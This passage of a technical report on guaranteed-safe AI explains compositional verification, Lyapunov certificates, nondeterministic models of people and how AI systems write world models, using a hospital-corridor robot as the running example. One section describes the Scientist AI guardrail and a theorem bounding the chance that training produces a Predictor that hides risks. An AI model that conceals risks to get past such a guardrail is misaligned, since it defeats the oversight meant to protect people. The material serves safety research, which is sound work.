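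In the example, the doors assumed nothing about the robot, but the rule can fail when each part relies on the other. Suppose the robot meets a motorised bed in a narrow stretch, and each will eventually back up if the other does. This would be true even if both stood still forever, so it does not prove that either will move.

Circular assumptions are sound when each component's guarantee for the next step depends only on what the other has done so far. Suppose that the robot keeps to its own half of the corridor for the next step if the bed has kept to its half so far, and vice versa. If both start in their own halves, both stay there through the first step, hence through the second, and so on. If each guarantee instead depended on what the other was doing at the same instant, both could leave their halves at once without violating either guarantee.

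Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build this delay into the definition of a component. A component has states $s$, receives inputs $i$, moves to a next state $u(s,i)$, and shows the outside world an output $v(s)$, which depends only on its present state. An engineer certifies it by checking two implications:

$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

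In words, if the state is safe ($\varphi$) and the input meets the assumption ($\alpha$), the next state is safe too, and a safe state always produces an output that meets the guarantee ($\gamma$). To connect several components, the engineer then checks only the wiring. The parts' guarantees and the assumption about the system's environment must together imply what each part assumes and the guarantee for the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that the combined system is then certified. Under a second rule in the same framework, a detailed system is certified if it maps correctly onto a coarser version that is certified.

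Their main new result concerns systems that change continuously, where "safe or unsafe" is often too crude. For these, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far a system is from its resting point and that shrinks as the system runs, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. When inputs disturb the system, the function $\varphi$ must satisfy

$$\dot\varphi \;\le\; \alpha(i) - \kappa(\varphi)$$

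Here $\dot\varphi$ is the rate at which $\varphi$ changes, $\kappa(\varphi)$ is how fast it would shrink without input, and $\alpha(i)$ is the most that the input $i$ can add. The effect of small disturbances therefore stays small. When components feed into one another, each one's output disturbs the next and uses up some of the shrinkage. Capucci and Myers call the amount used "slack". The combination is stable if enough shrinkage remains.

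As an illustration, suppose that the robot and the motorised bed pass each other, each steering to stay in its lane, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the sizes of their sideways errors. Left alone, each error shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, but each vehicle also swerves in response to the other's error, by a factor $k$:

$$\dot e_1 \le -e_1 + k\,e_2, \qquad \dot e_2 \le -e_2 + k\,e_1$$

Adding these gives a total error $E = e_1 + e_2$ with $\dot E \le -(1-k)E$. If $k = 0.5$, half of the shrinkage rate remains and the errors die away. If $k = 1.5$, the total error in the worst case doubles about every 1.4 seconds, even though each vehicle is stable when the other holds its line. A better proof could not establish stability in the second case, because the combined system is unstable.

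Capucci and Myers present only theory and leave practical implementations to future work. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) had already described a prototype of a related idea for systems with random disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues split a navigation task through nine rooms into shorter tasks of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one", and trained a neural controller for each, with a proven lower bound on its chance of success. The bound for a whole route is the product of the bounds for the tasks along it, so ten tasks guaranteed at 99 per cent each give about 90 per cent overall, and a guarantee of 99.9999 per cent over ten tasks requires roughly 99.99999 per cent for each. Žikelić and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into tightening the bound for a single task.

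Whether splitting a system reduces the work of analysing it depends on finding good assumptions. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) expected the method to help with large systems, and reported in *You assume, we guarantee* that its success "depends critically on the construction of suitable abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for the neighbouring parts. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) described how a learning algorithm could find the assumptions automatically, starting with rough ones and correcting them with counterexamples.

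*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tested every way of splitting each of several systems in two, using automatically generated assumptions and two different verifiers. Splitting made it possible to check larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger than the ones that could be checked whole. The paper called the results "discouraging". It covered only two-way splits and one family of methods for generating assumptions, so an engineer or a modern AI system might still do better with boundaries chosen for the purpose. But the results are a good reason not to treat the drop from $10^{20}$ to 10,000 as typical.

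### Modelling people without predicting them

The small corridor model contains no theory of human behaviour. At each step the nearest person may come closer, stay or move away, and the model assigns no probabilities to these options. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of nondeterminism for modelling people, though in their version each possible behaviour may itself involve chance.

Nondeterminism keeps the model small because the model only has to include each person's possible movements, not their reasons for moving. If it also recorded where each person was heading, with ten possible destinations for each of six people, it would have a million times as many states. It would also need rules for how people choose and change their destinations, which nobody could write with much confidence.

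But the guarantee has to hold for the worst behaviour in the set, which can make it very weak. Suppose the robot passes 200 hidden doorways a day, it brakes hard whenever someone steps out, and its wheels slip once in 10,000 hard stops. The table shows the bound on the chance of at least one slip per day under three assumptions about how people behave.

| What the model says about each doorway | Bound on the chance of a slip |
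|---|---|
| someone may or may not step out | 2 per cent |
| someone steps out at most once in 100 passes | 0.02 per cent |
| someone steps out once in 1,000 passes | 0.002 per cent |

The first row covers a day on which someone steps out of every one of the 200 doorways. It is a thousand times worse than the last row, but it needs no data. The middle row is a compromise that sets only an upper limit on the probability. A world model that returns a set of probability distributions can express all three, and the modeller has to decide which one the evidence from the ward can support.

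A model that lets people do anything within their speed limit is less useful for proving that the robot will get its work done than for proving that it avoids collisions. People in the model may stand in front of the robot forever, so no verifier can prove that the medicine will arrive. To prove it, the modeller has to add an assumption, for instance that nobody blocks the corridor for more than ten minutes, which is another claim about real people that somebody has to check.

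### Recording what influences what

In most systems, each variable depends directly on only a few others. A factored model, like the probabilistic networks of the previous section, stores each variable with only its direct influences. For 30 yes-or-no variables, a full table of joint probabilities has about a billion entries. If each variable has at most two direct influences, a factored model needs at most four numbers per variable, or 120 in all. If the influences are causal, the model can also predict the effects of interventions. An engineer can delete any variable that has no path of influence to the safety specification without affecting the safety analysis.

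A model with a short description can still take a lot of computation to analyse. The chain of 30 variables in the previous section was easy because a program could work along it, storing probabilities for one variable at a time. Suppose instead that the floor of a ward has 30 rows of 30 tiles, and that whether a tile is wet depends on the tile before it and the tile beside it. The description still needs only 3,600 numbers. But a program that works across the floor has to store the probability of each pattern of wet and dry tiles in a row, and a row has $2^{30}$ patterns, again about a billion. The amount of computation depends on how many variables the program must track together, and for a densely connected model this can be nearly all of them.

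Variables can also become dependent over time. For example, two visitors who have never met move independently until both step aside for the robot. After that, the position of one is evidence about the position of the other, so an exact analysis has to track their positions jointly. A neural network that steers the robot can create similar dependencies in a single step, because each command may depend on every beam of the scanner. Ammann writes that systems with neural controllers have dynamics "too entangled" for techniques designed around hand-written programs, and expects certificates to work better for them.

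### A common language for models

Modelling the corridor takes several kinds of mathematics. Differential equations describe the robot's motion, a list of states and transitions describes the doors, probabilities describe wheel slip, and nondeterminism describes the people. Each kind has its own modelling languages and verifiers, and a proof in one is not automatically valid in another. For example, the robot's engineers may prove from a differential equation that its stopping distance is at most half a metre. Before the proof about bands and doors can use that result, somebody has to show that one-second steps represent the continuous motion correctly.

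ARIA's programme is looking for one mathematical language for expressing and combining all these kinds of model. Ammann calls it a "meta-ontology", a common base on which people can define specialised languages as needed. The programme does not want to commit to any existing formalism, because each would limit what the tools can handle later. The language is meant to support state spaces that may be continuous or even infinite-dimensional, dynamics that may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic, and both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty in the same model. It must also express specifications, certificates and neural networks.

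The programme is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, with as few assumptions as possible about what they are made of. Circuit diagrams, the syntax trees of programs and chemical reaction networks are all diagrams of objects connected according to rules, so a theorem about connecting such diagrams applies to all of them. For example, in work funded by ARIA, Capucci and Myers developed a framework that covers step-by-step machines, decision processes with chance and hidden states, and differential equations, and supplies a version of the assume-guarantee rule for each.

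Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis for the database language SQL. The relational model made it possible to query almost any database with one language, when previously each had needed its own programs. The comparison expresses a hope, since the programme runs until the end of 2027 and plans to produce a reference definition with a library of theorems about composition. Codd's task was also easier in one respect, because tables of data do not interact with one another over time.

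David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, considers this framework the hard part of the approach and the one to work on first. Dalrymple does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale, and thinks that powerful AI will have to guide the search for proofs, using many kinds of argument besides one big abstraction. That search needs a language in which the pieces of an argument fit together. On this view, computing power and clever search will probably come anyway as AI improves, but a badly chosen framework would limit their uses.

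The need for a new common language is open to doubt. The seL4 and xv6 proofs used existing logics. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that science already combines approximate models at different levels, treating a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms, without one formal language for all of them. A common language is probably most needed in systems like the hospital, where software, machinery and people interact and an error in translating between two correct models can go unnoticed.

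### Choosing where to cut

Somebody still has to choose the distance bands, the door variable and the two-second assumption, though automated methods can take over a growing share of this work. *ConVer* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a contract for each function in a program, stating what the function requires, what it delivers and which data it may change. A model checker then tests whether the whole program meets its specification if every function satisfies its contract, and whether each function does satisfy it. The language model strengthens the contracts if the first check fails, because they guarantee too little, and relaxes them if the second fails, because they guarantee too much.

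This worked for 82 to 96 per cent of 45 simple programs, depending on the language model, but for only two or three of six parsers for X.509, a format for digital credentials. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), language models wrote contracts for short programming tasks from plain-English descriptions, and 67 to 81 per cent of the contracts were sound at the first attempt. These figures come from small programs, and some come from older models, so current systems may well do better.

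A contract can also pass its check because it guarantees very little. *VerusEval* (2026) warns that a tool that writes looser contracts can look more successful than its rivals without giving stronger guarantees. ConVer's whole-program check catches a weak contract where the missing guarantee matters for the specification, but most methods have no such check. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports that most work with language models covers only single functions and leaves people to judge whether the interfaces together meet the requirements. That judgement is getting harder as AI writes more of the code, since developers often lack a deep understanding of programs they did not write, as *FM-Agent* (2026) points out.

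ConVer's language model works backwards from a supplied specification. All its contracts concern code, which the model checker can analyse, whereas the corridor model's outermost assumptions concern doors and people. A verifier can prove that the robot is safe if doors take two seconds to open. If a technician then shortens the opening time to one second, the robot is no longer safe, even though every proof remains valid.

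Some systems are also hard to divide into parts small enough to check separately. In the example with ten components, the drop to 10,000 states required a 10-state summary of all nine neighbours together. If a component interacts differently with each neighbour and needs a separate 10-state summary of each, its check covers $100 \times 10^9 = 10^{11}$ states and takes more than a day instead of a thousandth of a second. If the summaries need all 100 states of each neighbour, checking the component separately saves nothing.

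People and robots may become coupled in this way over time. The small model treats people's walking speed as a fact about the hospital, which engineers can measure before the robot arrives. But nurses who notice that the robot always stops may begin to cut in front of it, and they may run past it if they find it too slow. The model's limit on walking speed then depends on how the robot behaves, and measurements taken before the robot arrived no longer support that limit.

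## How do AI systems write world models?

An engineer needs a model of a system before merging its states or splitting it into parts. Researchers are trying three ways to have AI write the model. A language model can write it as a program, a statistical method can weigh many candidate models against the evidence, or a neural network can learn from recordings to predict what happens next. Most experiments so far involve games and simulated robots, and they measure how well a planner performs with the resulting model. For a safety argument, the model also has to include events that a planner rarely encounters.

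### Writing the model as a program

Usually, a language model reads a description of the environment, some recorded transitions or both, and drafts a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Ordinary software runs the draft on every recorded transition and sends the mismatches back to the language model, which repairs the program. This repeats until the program matches every transition or the budget runs out.

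Suppose the hospital robot logs its position in metres, its speed and the speed its software commands, once a second. A first draft might be

```python
def step(position, speed, command):
    return position + command, command
```

This program assumes that the robot reaches its new speed at once. If the robot kept a steady speed in 940 of 1,000 logged transitions, the draft gets all 940 right. In one of the others, the robot was at 4.0 metres and moving at 1 metre per second when it received a command to stop, and it came to rest at 4.5 metres. The draft predicts 4.0. Given this mismatch, the language model might average the old and new speeds:

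```python
def step(position, speed, command):
    return position + (speed + command) / 2, command
```

The program now matches all 1,000 transitions. But a robot carrying a full load of saline takes longer to stop. If the robot never carried a full load during the logging, the program is still wrong about a loaded robot, and checking it against the log can't reveal the error.

A language model can also act as the world model itself by predicting the next state as text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with code, which gives the same result every time and which people can inspect and replay without the language model.

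Two systems from 2024 set the pattern for later ones. WorldCoder writes a Python program while it acts in an environment and corrects it as new observations arrive. A method by Nicola Dainese and colleagues searches a tree of possible programs. According to *ProDVI* (2026), the method repeatedly prompts a language model to generate, improve or fix a candidate program, using feedback from tests and recorded transitions.

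Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied the loop to ten board and card games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them. For each game, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the rules and records of five matches. It wrote correct programs for the five games without hidden information, and a standard search algorithm that planned with these programs played about as well as one that had the real rules. In nine of the ten games, search with the written programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. The exception was one of the invented card games.

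Gin rummy was the hardest game to model. After 500 requests to the language model, the program passed only about 80 per cent of its tests, probably because the scoring has several stages that depend on one another. Current language models are much better programmers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may no longer have this difficulty.

Card games also contain hidden information, like the person behind the linen trolley. The language model wrote an additional program that guesses the hidden cards. Software tests each guess by replaying it through the world model and checking that it reproduces what the player saw. When the language model could learn only from what one player sees, the accuracy of these guesses in new rounds of a bargaining game fell from 100 to 67 per cent. Even perfect accuracy would not be enough for a safety argument, because a correct guess shows one place where somebody could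 be standing and a verifier needs to account for all of them.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated part of the experiment. A planner using programs that scored perfectly on the recorded transitions beat the same language model 29–1 at Connect Four, and all the runs cost about $2 in total. But the paper distinguishes predicting accurately from being adequate for play, because random games rarely reach the positions that skilled players reach. A program can therefore pass every test and still be wrong about those positions.

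Newer systems start without any rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal, and leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent on it in March 2026. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a Python model of the game and checks it against all past observations. A helper program executes the agent's plans and stops as soon as the game differs from the model's prediction. The controlling software repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, since a simpler program is more likely to stay accurate in new situations. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

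A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared this design with simpler ones. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent that checked its program against past observations completed every public level. An agent that only had to keep a prose description of the game also completed every public level at the highest effort setting. A strong agent may therefore not need an explicit model to act well, but safety assurance still needs the code because a verifier cannot analyse a prose description.

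### Many small programs

Rewriting one large program whenever a prediction fails becomes harder as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". Each program $i$ gives a probability distribution $p_i$ over the next observation $o_{t+1}$, given the history $h_t$, and the system multiplies them together:

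$$p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)^{\theta_i}$$

The exponent $\theta_i$ is the program's weight. An optimiser chooses the weights that make the recordings most probable, and the system then deletes programs with very low weights. A program that makes no prediction about a feature assigns equal probability to every possible value, so it doesn't affect the combined prediction for that feature.

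Suppose one program for the corridor encodes the rule that people keep walking, and gives a probability of 0.8 to stepping forward, 0.1 to standing still and 0.1 to stepping back. Another encodes the rule that people stop when the robot is near, and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the same three moves. If the programs have weights of 1 and 0.5, their combined prediction is 68 per cent forward, 24 per cent still and 8 per cent back.

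PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines of code for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game, from less than a minute of recorded play. WorldCoder produced fewer than 100 lines, and in its model the player could fly around the map. A planner using PoE-World's model reached the key that earns the first points, while a standard learning method without a world model scored nothing after 20 million steps of practice. PoE-World did less well at *Pong*, where it lost by about 12 points on average, while the standard method won by 17 after the same amount of practice.

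PoE-World also avoids one kind of exponential growth. It assumes that, given the history, each feature of the next observation is independent of the others, so it can turn the products into probabilities one feature at a time. For seven movers with 20 positions each, this takes 7 × 20 = 140 terms instead of $20^7$, or about 1.3 billion. But the model then treats things that move together as if they moved independently. If a porter pushing a bed is equally likely to wait or walk on, the model gives a one-quarter probability to the porter leaving without the bed and the same to the bed leaving without the porter.

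Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that their model tends to over-approximate the possible futures, but it does not do so in the way a safety proof needs. The system adds noise to every prediction so that no outcome has a probability of exactly zero. A verifier would therefore have to either allow for people jumping across the corridor or ignore improbable outcomes and rely on the model's probabilities. Extra constraints that rule out impossible scenes raised the planner's successes in *Montezuma's Revenge* from two to five out of nine. Yet the share of observations that the model predicted exactly rose only from 30 to 31 per cent, so that score was a poor guide to the model's usefulness.

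### Finding the law and fitting the numbers

A language model that writes a whole program must choose both the form of each law and the numbers in it. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) separates these tasks. A language model proposes six programs with different structures, and an optimiser fits the constants in each to the recordings. The system then keeps the program that best predicts five steps ahead on recordings not used for fitting. For the hospital robot, one candidate might make braking depend on the load and another might not, and the optimiser would estimate the braking power for both.

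In one test, Bai and Xiong ran six earlier code-writing methods, including WorldCoder, on a simulated arm with two links. The resulting models moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, ignoring the joints. One language model in the new system proposed the correct geometry, and the optimiser recovered the link lengths to within 3 per cent. Another language model did not propose it, and no choice of constants could correct the error. That model succeeded after receiving a library of 24 general mechanisms it had written earlier. With a further stage of revision, the best version of the system completed 91.8 per cent of tasks across four simulated environments, compared with 96.2 per cent for a planner that used the real simulator.

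The remaining errors matter for safety because they involve situations that rarely appear in the recordings. Two runs found the same law for the arm with almost the same constants, but only one limited how far the elbow could bend. Without the limit, the planner commanded impossible angles and failed more often. The prediction error was almost the same in both runs, because the arm rarely reached its limit in the recordings. In another environment, only 21 of 892 recorded transitions touched a wall, and the revised models still let the moving point pass through it. A hospital's logs probably have a similar gap, with many hours of ordinary walking and very few near misses.

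In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) compared LLM-generated world models with references written by people. They found that a program can run without errors and still have the wrong structure from the start.

### Weighing many candidate models

Bai and Xiong's system keeps one program and discards five, although the recordings may not settle which is right. Bayesian inference keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability:

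$$P(T\mid D) \;\propto\; P(D\mid T)\,P(T)$$

$T$ is a theory (here, a candidate world model) and $D$ is the data. The prior $P(T)$ is the theory's probability before the data, the likelihood $P(D\mid T)$ is how probable the theory makes the data, and the posterior $P(T\mid D)$ is the theory's probability after the data. A common prior favours short theories by halving the probability for each extra bit of description. A theory that is 20 bits longer than its rival must make the data about a million times more probable to have the same posterior.

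Three theories about a doorway that the robot cannot see into might be that somebody steps out once in 100 passes, once in 1,000 passes, or never. If the three start out equally probable and the robot passes 200 times without meeting anyone, the probability of that result under each theory is $0.99^{200} = 0.13$, $0.999^{200} = 0.82$ and 1, so the posteriors are 7, 42 and 51 per cent. The chance that somebody steps out on the next pass, averaged over the theories, is about 1 in 900. If somebody then steps out, the probability of "never" drops to zero, the other two move to 62 and 38 per cent, and the chance on the following pass rises to about 1 in 150. A system that kept only the most probable theory after the first 200 passes would have given this event a probability of zero.

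For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to rest on a distribution over world models instead of a single one. But exact posteriors are feasible only when there are few theories or the theories have a convenient form, because a program must divide the products by their sum over all theories to turn them into probabilities. Suppose a theory states only which of 30 variables directly influence which, and an engineer has already fixed the order in which influence can run. There are still 435 possible influences, and therefore $2^{435}$, or about $10^{131}$, theories. If the theories are programs of any length, there are infinitely many. Computing even one likelihood may require a sum over all the possibilities for what nobody observed, such as where people were standing behind the trolley.

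Sampling avoids computing the sum over theories because it uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, in which the sum cancels out. A simple sampler starts with one theory and proposes a small change to it. If the new theory has a larger product $P(D\mid T)\,P(T)$, the sampler moves to it. If the product is ten times smaller, the sampler moves with a probability of one tenth. As long as each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, and the changes can eventually lead from any theory to any other, the sampler in the long run spends time on each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. However, a very different theory may explain the data just as well, and a sampler that makes small changes may take impractically long to find it.

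A neural network can learn to propose probable theories directly. Most of the computation happens during training, so answering each later question takes little. However, if the network never proposes a certain kind of theory, its answers may look confident, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, from researchers at LawZero and several universities, is the most ambitious plan of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates how probable any statement is, given others. Its target is the posterior over an enormous class of causal models. Each model works like a program that determines, partly by chance, which statements are true. The prior over models should be broad and could favour short ones. Nobody writes out the models or the posterior.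 A second learned component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements that bear on a question. The Predictor evaluates these statements and averages the results.

The training data must separate facts from claims. If a ward manager writes that nobody runs in the corridor, the data records as fact only that the manager wrote it. The claim itself is a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is to be true, partly by comparing possible explanations for the manager's remark. When the system is in use, a guardrail withholds any answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by too much.

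The main safety theorem concerns "dangerous" Predictors, which would raise the odds of that harm above a set threshold even behind the guardrail. At any point in training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by how badly they do on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a fraction. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band and training could raise this at most a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. But they acknowledge that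 nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

The paper proves the inequality and argues, without proof, that the right-hand side should be small. Its claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and they assume that a correct causal model is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. For example, if nothing in the data indicates that nurses run during emergencies, the Predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still underestimate the danger to them. The theorem addresses whether training produces a Predictor that hides risks, not whether the Predictor's model of the hospital is correct.

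### Learning the dynamics directly

A neural network can also learn to predict the next observation without producing any statement or program. In a simple version, a network $f_w$ with weights $w$ takes the current observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error

$$\sum_t \big\lVert f_w(o_t,a_t) - o_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

Each recording contains its own answers, so nobody has to label the doors or people or decide which of them matter. With more data and computing power, the same procedure can produce a larger and usually better model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the variety of the training data limits how well such a model can generalize, and that only the internet has enough variety. Ordinary videos show how objects fall, how people move and how one thing disappears behind another. But they don't record a robot's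 commands, so the proposed method must infer the actions and then train the model further on a small set of real robot data.

The network's knowledge is spread across its weights, so no single line sets how fast people can walk. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite Diamond, a game simulator trained on almost 100 hours of footage, in which players still sometimes walk through walls or teleport. An engineer could find and correct the rule about walls in a program. To fix a network, the engineer can add more footage of walls, but further tests cannot show that the fault is gone in every situation.

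The *Roadmap* says that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed dataset. It proposes a model that keeps adapting to the place where it is used. This could make the predictions more accurate, but each update would change the model after its safety review.

### Must a safety model be symbolic?

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model that restrains a neural network should itself consist of symbolic AI or conventional software. In Worden's account, engineers trust a device because they have a theory of how it works that is simple enough to test. Success in the tests supports the theory, which then covers untested cases. Worden contrasts this with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, those 120 answers are right, but any other may be wrong. Worden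 likens a neural network to this table because the only complete theory of the network is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use that theory is to run the network.

This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A model is understandable if a short theory can explain it, and being symbolic doesn't guarantee that, since even a lookup table is conventional software. A 4,000-line program whose predictions depend on hundreds of fitted weights is easy to read line by line, but its overall behaviour may be hard to foresee. It is also possible to prove general properties of some neural networks. Žikelić and colleagues, for example, proved lower bounds on the success of small neural controllers.

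Tests can support a general claim about a black box too, if they resemble its actual use. After $n$ random tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and the result holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. An explicit theory helps most with such changes, because it includes the conditions under which its predictions hold.

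The best reason to use learned models is that people cannot write rules for everything a sensor records. Even the code-writing systems depend on other software to turn images into lists of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt an object detector by hand for each game, and Bai and Xiong used a small neural network for one of their four environments. In Bai and Xiong's comparison from images alone, code had a success rate of 87.6 per cent and the best purely neural model 85.8 per cent. Code did better on the two-link arm (100 against 86 per cent) but worse at pushing a T-shaped block (76 against 96). The systems used different planners, so the figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that neither approach is better at prediction in general, so the main argument for code in a safety case is that people can read it.

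### Which approach deals with exponential growth?

| | Can people read it? | Data needed | What happens as the environment grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes, though thousands of lines may interact | Can be a few minutes of recordings, plus the language model's prior knowledge | The text grows with the number of different rules, the state space exponentially |
| Bayesian inference | Each candidate, if it is a program, but not a network that approximates the posterior | Works with little data, but then many candidates remain | The number of candidates can also grow exponentially |
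| Neural network | Hardly | Often many hours of recordings, up to internet-scale video | The network can stay the same size, but the number of possible futures still grows exponentially |

Suppose six people in the corridor can each step forward, stand still or step back at every tick. In ten ticks, they can move in $3^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$, different ways. A video model generates one of these futures at a time, which takes about as long for six people as for two, but the number of possible futures still grows exponentially with the number of people. A million generated videos would cover almost none of them, and an engineer can't tell from the model's weights which futures could safely be treated as the same.

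Writing a world model as a program doesn't reduce the number of possible futures, and neither does running it. Lehrach and colleagues' planner runs 1,000 simulations before each move, which is often enough to play well but proves nothing about the futures it didn't simulate. A program helps because its code can show that one rule applies to all six people and that a collision depends only on the nearest person. These two facts justified shrinking the corridor model to 12 states. So code makes exponential growth manageable only if its structure allows such simplifications and a person or another AI system finds them.

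Bayesian inference adds a second source of growth, because a safety proof must cover every candidate model that still has significant probability. One model can stand for several: if the candidates put the top walking speed at 1.5, 2 and 3 metres per second and otherwise agree, a proof for 3 covers them all. Candidates that disagree about which variables exist are harder to combine. Approximating the posterior with a neural network only hides the problem, because the network outputs a single probability without listing the models behind it.

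Developers can also combine code with a learned model. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program written by an AI agent determines what happens in a virtual world, and a neural network turns each state into realistic video. For a hospital robot with a camera, engineers could use a verifier to prove properties of the program and use the video to test whether the robot recognises a child beside a trolley. If the network generated unrealistic images of children, the camera tests would be less reliable, but the proofs about the program would still hold.

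## How faithful are the models that AI systems write?

An AI system could write a model of a robot's corridor in which doors open and close but nobody comes through them. The model would have mechanical validity, meaning that it runs and is internally consistent (its probabilities add up to 1, for example), and a verifier might well prove the robot safe in it. But it would lack model fidelity, which is how well a model matches the real situation in the respects that the safety claim depends on. Software can check mechanical validity, but fidelity is harder to measure because somebody first has to decide what a correct model would look like.

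### A test with 44 scenarios

Djaffal and colleagues measured both. They wrote nine games with known rules, 11 situations involving scarce resources or conflicting interests, and 14 cultural scenarios in which the right behaviour may depend on local customs, plus ten toy environments to test their scoring software. In one cultural scenario, a robot sets out seats for a corporate dinner, and the host and a member of staff want different arrangements. Five language models turned the games, situations and cultural scenarios into formal models. The results cover 410 unrepaired first attempts, with 135 for games, 135 for situations and 140 for cultural scenarios.

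Each formal model was a partially observable stochastic game, which describes several players acting in a shared world. In the corridor, the players could be the robot and a visitor, and a state would record where both are and whether a door is open. At each step, every player picks an action, such as moving or waiting. The model gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and the players' joint action $a$. Each player then observes only part of the result. For example, a linen trolley might hide the visitor from the robot.

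A mechanical audit ran each model and looked for faults such as probabilities that don't add up to 1. A structural check compared the model with a reference. A semantic check used software to search the model for items on a prewritten list of content that should or should not be there.

For the games, the structural check first matched up players, states and actions, since equivalent models may name them differently, and then followed both models for up to three steps. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the AI-written model reproduces. Precision is the share of the AI-written model's structure that the reference supports. The F1 score combines them:

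$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}$$

As a simplified example, suppose a reference for the corridor allows 10 different steps and an AI-written model allows 16, of which 8 are in the reference. Coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. A perfect match scores 1.

Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median 0.178, so more than half of the game models scored well below the mean. The table gives each language model's average scores. The scores for situations come from a looser comparison that counts shared features, so they can't be compared with the scores for games.

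| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Games: F1 | Exact matches (of 27) | Situations: coverage | Situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

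### Added and missing structure

In the games, precision was lower than coverage for all five language models, so they tended to add structure that the reference lacked. Claude Opus 5 did this most. All 27 of its game models ran, yet it had the lowest mean F1. In one bidding game, the reference has two bid levels and the rules exclude invented amounts. Claude's version allowed bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3, had 101 states and scored 0.04. The semantic check passed all 135 game models, including this one.

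In the situations, four of the five language models made the opposite error. They left out most of what the reference contained, though most of what they did write was in it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest coverage, and only one of its 11 valid models gave any player a choice between actions. In a corridor model built that way, the visitor would always follow the same path, and a safety proof would cover only that path. Mechanical validity was also lower here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the audit every time, but the other three passed only 16 or 17 times out of 27.

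Djaffal and colleagues conclude that language models mostly omit structure in open-ended situations. But in their cultural scenarios, as in the games, every language model had higher coverage than precision, which doesn't fit that conclusion. An engineer therefore can't tell in advance whether to expect mostly missing structure or mostly incorrect additions.

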